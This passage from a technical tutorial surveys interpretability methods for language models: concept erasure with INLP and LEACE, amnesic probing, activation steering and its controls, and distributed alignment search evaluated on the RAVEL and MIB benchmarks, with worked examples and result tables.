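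Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions that classifier uses, trains another on what remains, and continues until no new classifier beats guessing. In the example, the second round deletes everything that is left, including fame. When they used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85 per cent of the time.

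One step is enough if it gives all classes the same mean activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower average loss than a constant prediction. It is sufficient for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class mean. If the classes share a mean, the classifier makes the same prediction at every class mean, and making that prediction for every input would give an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

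LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two classes with difference of means $\delta$, their formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The fraction reads the concept along the direction that separates the classes best, and the subtraction then moves the activation along the direction in which the class means differ. In the example, these are $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The formula sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, so that true and false statements both end up at $(-3,-3)$, $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$. Truth has gone, and fame is exactly as it was.

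An ordinary projection along the difference of means also equalises the means in one step, though it may change the activations more. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared this projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed the rest of the space less.

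LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image networks' activations for photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attribute had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might still use what LEACE leaves behind.

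### What the network can no longer do

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by deleting them from its final layer with INLP and measuring how often it still predicted the correct word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time, because its input in this experiment included the word it had to predict.

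| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
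| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that BERT didn't use. A probe identifies them with about 84 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 for always giving the more common answer, and deleting this information did no harm. But the result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3.

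Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion ($p = 0.87$). With only six properties, a rank correlation had to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted. Deleting grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. After subtracting the damage from random deletion, deleting the 45 parts of speech did the most damage, at 44 points, while deleting grammatical relations did only 5 points.

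A second control tests whether the deletion removed anything besides the property. After the deletion, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information along with the grammatical relations.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 labels, deleting them from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the labels partly decodable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Deletion did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which had little effect before layer 8. An experimenter could therefore reach different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech, depending on the method.

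Deleting information from one layer may also miss its use in other layers, so Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to delete part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models in turn. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension did not change it. SAL, another eraser that also equalises the class means but makes larger changes, raised the error to 3.24. They point out that using only SAL would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

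LEACE may overestimate it too. Pythia-12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that predictor, so some of the damage probably comes from giving later layers activations they can't handle. The random control doesn't rule this out, because deleting the part-of-speech dimensions is probably a larger change than deleting random ones. Seventeen random dimensions out of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 contain on average 0.4 per cent of the variance, and the part-of-speech dimensions probably contain much more.

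### When deletion removes a correlate

INLP deletes whatever its classifiers use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can include features of something else even when the classifier has no need of them. They consider a network trained for a main task and a concept that someone wants to delete. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

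- The activation splits cleanly into concept features $z_p$ and main-task features $z_m$.
- The concept features alone can separate the concept's labels perfectly with a linear boundary.
- Among the training examples closest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only $z_p$, the main-task features also separate the concept's labels.
- The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution on separable data.

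Under these conditions, the trained probe always puts some weight on $z_m$. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, and write activations as $(z_p, z_m)$. The concept is present at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(3, -0.5)$ and absent at $(-1,-0.5)$ and $(-3, 0.5)$. The direction $(1,0)$ classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. The probe instead learns $(2,1)$, which also classifies them correctly but has a margin of 1.12, because giving weight to the main-task feature moves the two nearest examples further from the boundary.

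Deleting $(2,1)$ turns the second coordinate into $0.8\,z_m - 0.4\,z_p$. A main-task classifier that used only $z_m$ now depends on the concept, even though the deletion was meant to remove the concept's influence. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of deletion can't undo this mixing and that enough of them can destroy the whole activation.

They tested this on a network they had trained to recognise contradictions between sentences. The concept to delete was negation, the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody". To make sure the classifier didn't use negation, they trained it only on examples with the same negation label. A correct deletion should then have left its accuracy unchanged. But whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier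 had relied on negation. Comparing with random directions would probably not reveal the mistake, since random directions mostly miss the main-task features that INLP had found.

Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset, where a classifier had to recognise sentences containing number words and INLP was used to remove sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80 per cent of examples, the classifier ignored length before the deletion, but after INLP was stopped at the first drop in accuracy, the classifier's predictions changed by about 25 points with length.

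LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but correlated labels are a problem for it too. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the main task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. Pneumothorax appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, so the average activations of the two groups differ partly because of pneumothorax. When LEACE equalises those averages, it also removes part of the difference between healthy and collapsed lungs. The AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. That drop includes the effect of losing information about lungs, so it can't be taken as a measure of how much the probe had relied on tubes.

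He and colleagues instead equalised the tube groups separately among images with and without pneumothorax. The probe then scored 0.865, and among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes were about as hard to detect as after LEACE. They prove that, when the two labels are correlated, any deletion that equalises the groups both overall and within each diagnosis must also remove the difference in means between diagnoses. Equalising the groups separately had little or no advantage on pairs of face attributes that were only weakly correlated.

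Holstege and colleagues instead propose searching for the concept and the main-task feature together. They fit two logistic regressions at once, one for each set of labels, and require the two directions to be at right angles. An inner loop keeps deleting main-task directions until none remain, so the next concept direction can't contain any of them. An outer loop then deletes that concept direction from the original activations and starts again, using statistical tests to decide when to stop. On two image datasets and MultiNLI, this removed less of the main-task feature than earlier methods did.

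The assumption that the directions are at right angles is a strong one. In the two-coordinate example, the directions for truth and fame are 45 degrees apart, and superposition would make such overlaps common. Holstege and colleagues reply that large subspaces may still have informative parts at right angles to each other. Their method also needs labels for the correlate, so it can't protect against correlates nobody has thought of.

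### Adding a direction

Researchers can also add a multiple of a direction instead of deleting it, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and see whether the output changes as the concept would predict. Marks and Tegmark used this to compare directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression. Their prompt contained two Spanish translations already marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement and measured how much the answer changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labeled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or the reverse.

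| Training data and direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely text, logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
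| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction is far more effective than the logistic regression direction, although both classify the translations about equally well. This fits the argument that logistic regression finds a direction that is good for telling true statements from false ones but differs from the direction along which truth changes the activation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap in effectiveness is much smaller and sometimes reversed.

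Part of the gap may come from the shifts having different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, the shift turned the average false statement into the average true one. If the two directions are at an angle $\varphi$, this makes the logistic shift $\cos\varphi$ times as long as the difference-of-means shift. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means gives a shift of $(4,0)$ and logistic regression gives $(2,-2)$, which moves the activation half as far along the truth coordinate.

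The last two rows are the most troubling for a claim about truth. Marks and Tegmark trained these directions on nonfactual text that ended with either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable one. Probes trained on this text do worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet a shift along the difference of means closed 70 per cent of the gap from false to true in the smaller model. One possible reason is that truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish translations ($r = 0.95$). But the comparison includes no random directions, so we can't tell how much any shift of that size would change the answers.

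### Controls for a steering claim

The most common control is a random direction of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls for directions derived from contrasting examples. The first repeats the search with shuffled labels. The resulting direction still reflects how real examples differ, whereas a random direction points mostly where activations hardly vary. The second scales random directions until they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. Across 109 settings, the real directions shifted the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on held-out examples, while the shifts from all three controls stayed near zero. Even so, according to the paper, the direction need not be the behaviour's only representation.

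A random direction can be too weak a comparison to show that an effect is specific to the direction tested. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector scored 0.544 and a random direction scored 0.175, but three non-random comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect wasn't specific to the target.

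The same paper notes that its steering vectors were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation. Suppose false statements ordinarily have projections near $-2$ and true ones near $2$. If the network uses this difference, a shift of 4 should already change many answers. An effect that appears only at a shift of 40 may only show how the network reacts to activations it never produces on its own. Testing a range of strengths distinguishes the two cases, and Marks and Tegmark's scaling helps because it keeps the shift close to the ordinary difference.

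Effects on unrelated outputs show whether a shift is specific. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides the change in the target answer by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which varies the steering strength with the context, even random directions partly steered models on film reviews. Random directions tuned for mathematics problems lowered average accuracy across 11 tasks by 9 to 13 points. A test on the target task alone could show a gain and miss this kind of damage.

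### Why an effect doesn't show ordinary use

Even a specific effect at a modest strength doesn't establish that the network normally uses the direction. For small changes, the direction's contribution to the difference between two ordinary inputs is roughly

$$\text{sensitivity of the output to } v \;\times\; \text{difference in their projections onto } v .$$

Steering tests only whether the network's output is sensitive to changes along the direction, because the researcher supplies the change. It can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway, where ordinary inputs have nearly the same projection onto the direction.

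Adding a direction can also change which word the model outputs without the direction representing the concept behind that word. The last step of a language model compares the final activation with a vector for each token. Adding the vector for "TRUE" near the end would make the model answer TRUE to almost anything, but that vector needn't carry any information about the statement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a related pattern in a small Gemma model. Five groups of factual concepts could be decoded at layer 15, but steering had no effect there. Steering worked only at later layers such as 22, where the concepts lined up with the vectors for output tokens.

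Swapping the answer labels can test whether a direction represents truth or only promotes a particular word. If the prompt asks for "FALSE" after correct statements and "TRUE" after incorrect ones, a direction for truth should push the model towards "FALSE". *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports such a test. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them. Part of it stayed attached to the same word, which is evidence against the direction being an abstract signal for the correct answer.

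Deletion is a more direct test than addition of whether the network ordinarily uses a direction, because it removes only variation that was already there. If adding the direction changes the answers but deleting it doesn't, the network may never have used it. Or the network may have a second copy of the information or recompute it in a later layer, so a null result from deletion isn't decisive. Deletion can also produce unnatural activations. If every ordinary statement has a projection between 10 and 14, setting it to zero creates a value that no ordinary statement produces. LEACE reduces this risk by moving activations towards their mean, and taking the value from another real input also reduces it.

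## Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Taking the replacement value from another real input also lets researchers predict a specific new answer, but they need a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answers to do so. Deleting a direction should only make the network worse at its task, which many other kinds of damage would also do.

### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that was further trained to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item's price was between two given amounts and no otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then says yes if both are true. The results of the two checks are intermediate variables.

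Suppose one prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The price fails the lower check and passes the upper one, so the answer is no. Another prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so the answer is also no. If the algorithm runs on the first prompt but uses the result of the lower check from the second, both checks pass and the answer becomes yes.

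If Alpaca implements this algorithm and stores the lower check in some subspace, swapping the contents of that subspace should also produce a yes. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The network runs on one input, the base, while part of its activation comes from another input, the source. Let $V$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The new activation is

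$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The vector $h'$ matches the source within the subspace spanned by the columns of $V$, and matches the base in every direction orthogonal to that subspace. For $k=1$, this is the swap of projections between a true and a false statement described earlier.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its activation has two coordinates, or neurons,

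$$h = (0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\;\; 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2),$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, so $x_1$ lies along $v = (0.94, 0.34)$ and not along either neuron.

Take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,0)$ as the source. Their activations are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and $(0.94, 0.34)$, with sums of 0.60 and 1.28, so the network answers "false" to both. The difference between them is $(1.28, -0.60)$, and its projection onto $v$ is 1. The swap therefore gives

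$$h' = (-0.34, 0.94) + 1 \cdot (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28),$$

which adds up to 1.88. The network now answers "true", as it should with $x_1 = 1$ from the source and $x_2 = 1$ from the base.

Swapping only the first neuron also works for this pair, giving $(0.94, 0.94)$. But if the source is $(1,1)$, the same swap gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, and the network wrongly answers "false". A single success is therefore weak evidence, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the IIA is 100 per cent for $v$ and 94 per cent for the first neuron, even though that neuron's direction is 20 degrees away from $v$. Any direction within three degrees of $v$ also scores 100 per cent, so even a perfect IIA doesn't single out one direction.

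### Distributed alignment search

In the example, we know the rotation. In a real network researchers have to search for it, and Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$, and start with $k$ random directions at right angles to each other.
2. Draw a base and a source, and run the algorithm with the variable's value swapped to get the predicted output $y^*$.
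3. Run the frozen network on both inputs, swap the subspace, and let the network finish its run on the base.
4. Compute the cross-entropy $-\log p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability the network now gives to the predicted output. Use the gradient to adjust the directions, keeping them at right angles.
5. Repeat for many pairs, then measure IIA.

An ordinary probe is trained on labels that describe the inputs, whereas the labels in DAS are the outputs that the algorithm predicts after a swap. The DAS search therefore directly optimises the effect the researcher later reports, and a high IIA on the training pairs may only mean that the optimisation worked. In the Alpaca study, the rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries and was trained on 20,000 examples.

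The test pairs must therefore be new, and preferably made from new inputs. A thousand inputs make almost a million ordered pairs, so a test pair can be new even if the search used both of its inputs in other pairs.

### Equality relations in a small network

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a feed-forward network that compares two pairs of objects. Given four objects $w, x, y, z$, each a random vector, the network should answer "true" if $w = x$ and $y = z$ are both true or both false. It got every held-out example right. They hypothesized that it works out $w = x$ and $y = z$ separately and then compares the results.

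In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent with eight directions per variable and 88 per cent with one. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60 per cent. In the next two layers, DAS reached at most 57 and 50 per cent, possibly because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

These scores come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. Overfitting is still unlikely, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free angles and the search used 640,000 pairs.

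A perfect swap can still move something other than the variable the researcher named. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues searched the subspace for $w=x$ for a smaller one that carried the identity of $w$. Accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance, so the network seems to store whether $w$ and $x$ are equal rather than which objects they are.

The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the hypothesised variable is whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 100 per cent. Within that subspace, it also found smaller ones for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the larger subspace encodes the two words rather than the relation between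 them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation that later layers compute from them, which explains the perfect score.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues extended the method into Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap. A mask sets how much of each rotated coordinate comes from the source, and its values move towards 0 or 1 during training. In the successful runs, a variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions.

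They compared four algorithms that all solve the task: the one with two checks, a version that swaps only the lower check, one that computes the midpoint between the bounds and the price's distance from it, and one that stores the two bounds together as an interval. They searched at seven layers and at each token from the price onwards, and measured IIA on 1,000 held-out examples. The table gives the best score over layers, positions and three runs.

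| Variable swapped, and prompt | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower check | 85% | 90% |
| Lower and upper checks | 85% | 86% |
| Midpoint | 85% | 70% |
| Interval | 85% | 72% |
| Lower check, new bounds | 95% | 95% |
| Both checks, irrelevant sentence in front | 84% | 83% |
| Both checks, "True" and "False" as answers | 84% | 83% |

With a random rotation, IIA is about 50 per cent for the checks and 60 per cent for the midpoint and the interval, so the search improved those last two only a little. Picking the best position adds at most a few points with 1,000 test examples, which is too little to explain the success of the checks.

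The changed prompts are the stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues fitted the subspace on prompts whose bounds were always 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it on prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. A subspace that only recorded whether the price was above 5.49 would have failed this test, because a price of 3.00 is above the new lower bound but below 5.49. The irrelevant sentences, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams", moved the instruction to later positions but did not change the score much.

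Changing the answer words mattered only at the last token in the top layers, where a subspace fitted with "yes" and "no" worked less well with "True" and "False". Those layers probably hold the word that Alpaca is about to output. This is similar to the steering experiments, where part of the effect depended on the particular word.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. The best IIA was 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer. IIA fell to zero on all the changed prompts, which showed that the fit had no connection with the task.

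A failed search is harder to interpret. Besides a non-linear representation, it could mean that the network uses an algorithm nobody has proposed.

### RAVEL: the intended change and its side effects

Suppose DAS finds a subspace for the country a city is in. Swapping it between Baghdad and Paris should make the network place Baghdad in France. If the subspace fits only a few cities, the swap will fail for new ones. If it depends on the prompt's wording, the swap will fail in new templates. And if it holds all the network's information about the city, the swap will also change answers unrelated to the country. A good held-out test checks for all three problems.

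In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that does so for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind of entity has four to six attributes, such as a city's country, language and time zone. For Llama-2-7B, they kept only the entities and prompts on which the model usually answers correctly, and swapped subspaces at the last token of the entity's name.

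For example, the base might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent subspace should change the answer from Europe to Asia. With "People in Paris speak" as the base, the same swap should leave the answer as French. Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for the base's entity $E$, and $A_{E'}$ for its value for the source's entity $E'$. Huang and colleagues define three scores for a subspace meant to hold $A$:

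- Cause is the share of swaps that change the answer from $A_E$ to $A_{E'}$ when the base asks about $A$.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave the answer at $B_E$ when the base asks about another attribute $B$, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of the two, $\tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$.

They split the data in two ways. The Entity setting uses half the entities for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates in all three. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

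Ordinary linear probes perform very differently in these settings. At layer 7, a probe for a city's latitude was right 18 per cent of the time for new cities and 100 per cent of the time for known cities in new templates. Probes for every attribute scored at least 99 per cent in the Context setting, largely because they could memorise the entities, which a test that varied only the wording would not have revealed.

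Huang and colleagues found probe subspaces with an adversarial method that looks for the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest to predict. Principal component analysis (PCA) and SAEs find their directions without labels, so the researchers then used a linear classifier to select the ones that predict the attribute. Multi-task DAS extends the DAS loss with a term that penalises changes to the other attributes.

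| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new templates | Cause, new cities | Iso, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 35.2% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% | 23.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 51.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5 per cent on new entities. An intervention that did nothing would score close to 50 per cent, because it would score almost 100 per cent on Iso and almost zero on Cause. The SAE and the probe did no better than that on new entities, and PCA did worse. The two scores for cities are therefore more informative than the average. The SAE swaps have few side effects mainly because they have little effect overall. DAS changes the intended attribute most often, but about half of its swaps also change answers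 that should stay the same.

A city's continent was easy to decode with a probe but hard to change by swapping a probe's subspace. A linear probe at layer 7 identified the continent of new cities 96 per cent of the time. Swapping the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 produced the intended continent in only 21 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for DAS.

A low Iso score can come from the model rather than the method. Every supervised method had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. If Llama infers a city's language from its country, successfully changing the country should change the language too. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable in the model. Iso also covers only the listed attributes, and multi-task DAS optimises it directly, so side effects on unlisted attributes could go unnoticed.

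### MIB: harder variables and simpler baselines

*RAVEL* varies facts the network has learned about an entity. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adds variables that a network would have to compute while doing a task. It includes multiple-choice questions, science questions, two-digit addition, a version of *RAVEL* and indirect object identification. The private test set for indirect object identification uses names that are absent from the public data. *MIB* drops any pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly.

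One multiple-choice prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour, and four lettered options. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If the source's right answer is fourth, swapping its position into the base should make the network output the base's fourth letter. Swapping in the answer letter instead should make it output the source's letter, whatever its position. The test pairs use different letters and positions, so the two swaps should produce different outputs.

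For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masking, which learns which coordinates to swap. They applied masking to neurons, principal components and SAE latents, and also swapped the full activation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later added random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the DAS subspaces. The table gives average IIA across layers for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best layer in brackets.

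| Method | Answer letter | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Masking, neurons | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Masking, principal components | 65% (99%) | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Masking, SAE latents | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Full activation | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |
| Random subspace | 16% (31%) | 33% (33%) | 26% (26%) |

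The best-layer scores for the answer letter are of little use for judging any method, since swapping the full activation also reaches 100 per cent. Close to the output, that swap replaces the base's answer with the source's. Position is a better test because the network must combine information from the source with letters from the base, and DAS clearly outperforms the other methods on it.

DAS leads partly because it is the only method in this comparison that learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while masking can only choose among existing coordinates. SAE latents had no such disadvantage against plain neurons, but still did no better overall.

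DAS did poorly on the carry variable, reaching 65 per cent in Llama and 35 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. On the *RAVEL* questions, half the swaps should change the answer and half should not, so a method that always or never changed the answer would score about 50 per cent. The best DAS scores were between 64 and 85 per cent, depending on the model and attribute.

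### Inputs on which the algorithm holds

An IIA of 78 per cent could mean that all swaps are slightly unreliable, or that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They need the classifier because anyone can raise IIA by discarding failed swaps afterwards.

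Li and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model trained to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false. DAS found a subspace for the final output with an IIA of about 78 per cent at an early position. In the group where swaps worked, $o_1$ and $o_2$ were almost never both true, so the output almost always equalled $o_3$. The subspace held $o_3$, but the researcher would have called it the output. Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the remaining steps.

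In another test, Gemma-2-2B read ten short descriptions such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the description by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were connected. Swaps mostly worked for the first three descriptions and the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier using SAE latents picked out a group of new inputs with an IIA of 98 per cent.

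The method can also make a useless subspace look successful within some groups of inputs. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, and its held-out IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Their procedure found two groups with an IIA of about 98 per cent, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The high scores within each group don't show that it separates even those languages. A group's score is convincing only if the group contains many swaps that should change the answer.

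### Using the network's own answers as labels

DAS needs an algorithm that can produce the predicted answer for every training pair. Muratore and Mathis replace this algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For multiple-choice questions, the list is the letters in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. They read that position from the probabilities the frozen network gives to the source's letters. The search then finds a subspace, which they call a carrier, that makes the base's probabilities follow the rule when swapped.

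On the multiple-choice, science and addition tasks, the method's best-layer IIA was at least as high as that of DAS in ten of twelve comparisons, and about a point lower in the other two. Some of this result came from using more training data and more updates. When both methods used the same amount of data and number of updates, they performed about equally well.

A carrier is supposed to describe the network rather than the task, so labels from the network have an advantage over correct answers when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained carriers on science questions in Gemma-2-2B, including ones the network got wrong. In 111 held-out pairs, the network had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, it gave the source's wrong answer in 85.9 per cent of these pairs with their method, which uses the network's labels, and in 72.1 per cent with a carrier trained on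 the correct answers.

They also tested whether a carrier for position still works when the labels change. When both prompts used lowercase letters, swaps worked every time. With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, they worked in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. With digits in the base, they worked in only 45 to 49 per cent, although Gemma answers 95 per cent of such questions correctly. The same subspace therefore carries the position in both formats, but the network doesn't rely on it alone when it answers with a digit. Carriers trained with DAS had the same weakness.

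Muratore and Mathis also controlled the answer without a source input, by training a small controller to move the activation within the carrier. The controller produced the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out requests for a position, compared with 34.2 per cent for the same controller in a random subspace. But it also reached 83.9 per cent in a subspace of principal components, so this level of control doesn't require a search for the variable. They acknowledge that even a successful carrier need not be unique and may work through a dormant pathway.

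## When a swap works through a pathway the network does not normally use

Even a swap that gives the predicted answer may have worked through a dormant pathway, one that hardly varies until an intervention activates it. Makelov and colleagues warn about such pathways. A network with three hidden coordinates is enough to show how this works.

### A network with three hidden coordinates

The network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

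$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 ,$$

which always equals $x$. The first coordinate carries $x$, but the output ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second has a strong influence on the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third passes $x$ on. (Their own version has $-2$ in place of $2$, which only reverses a sign.)

Take $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source. Swapping along $(0,0,1)$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ instead. The projections of the two activations onto $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so

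$$h' = (1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1),$$

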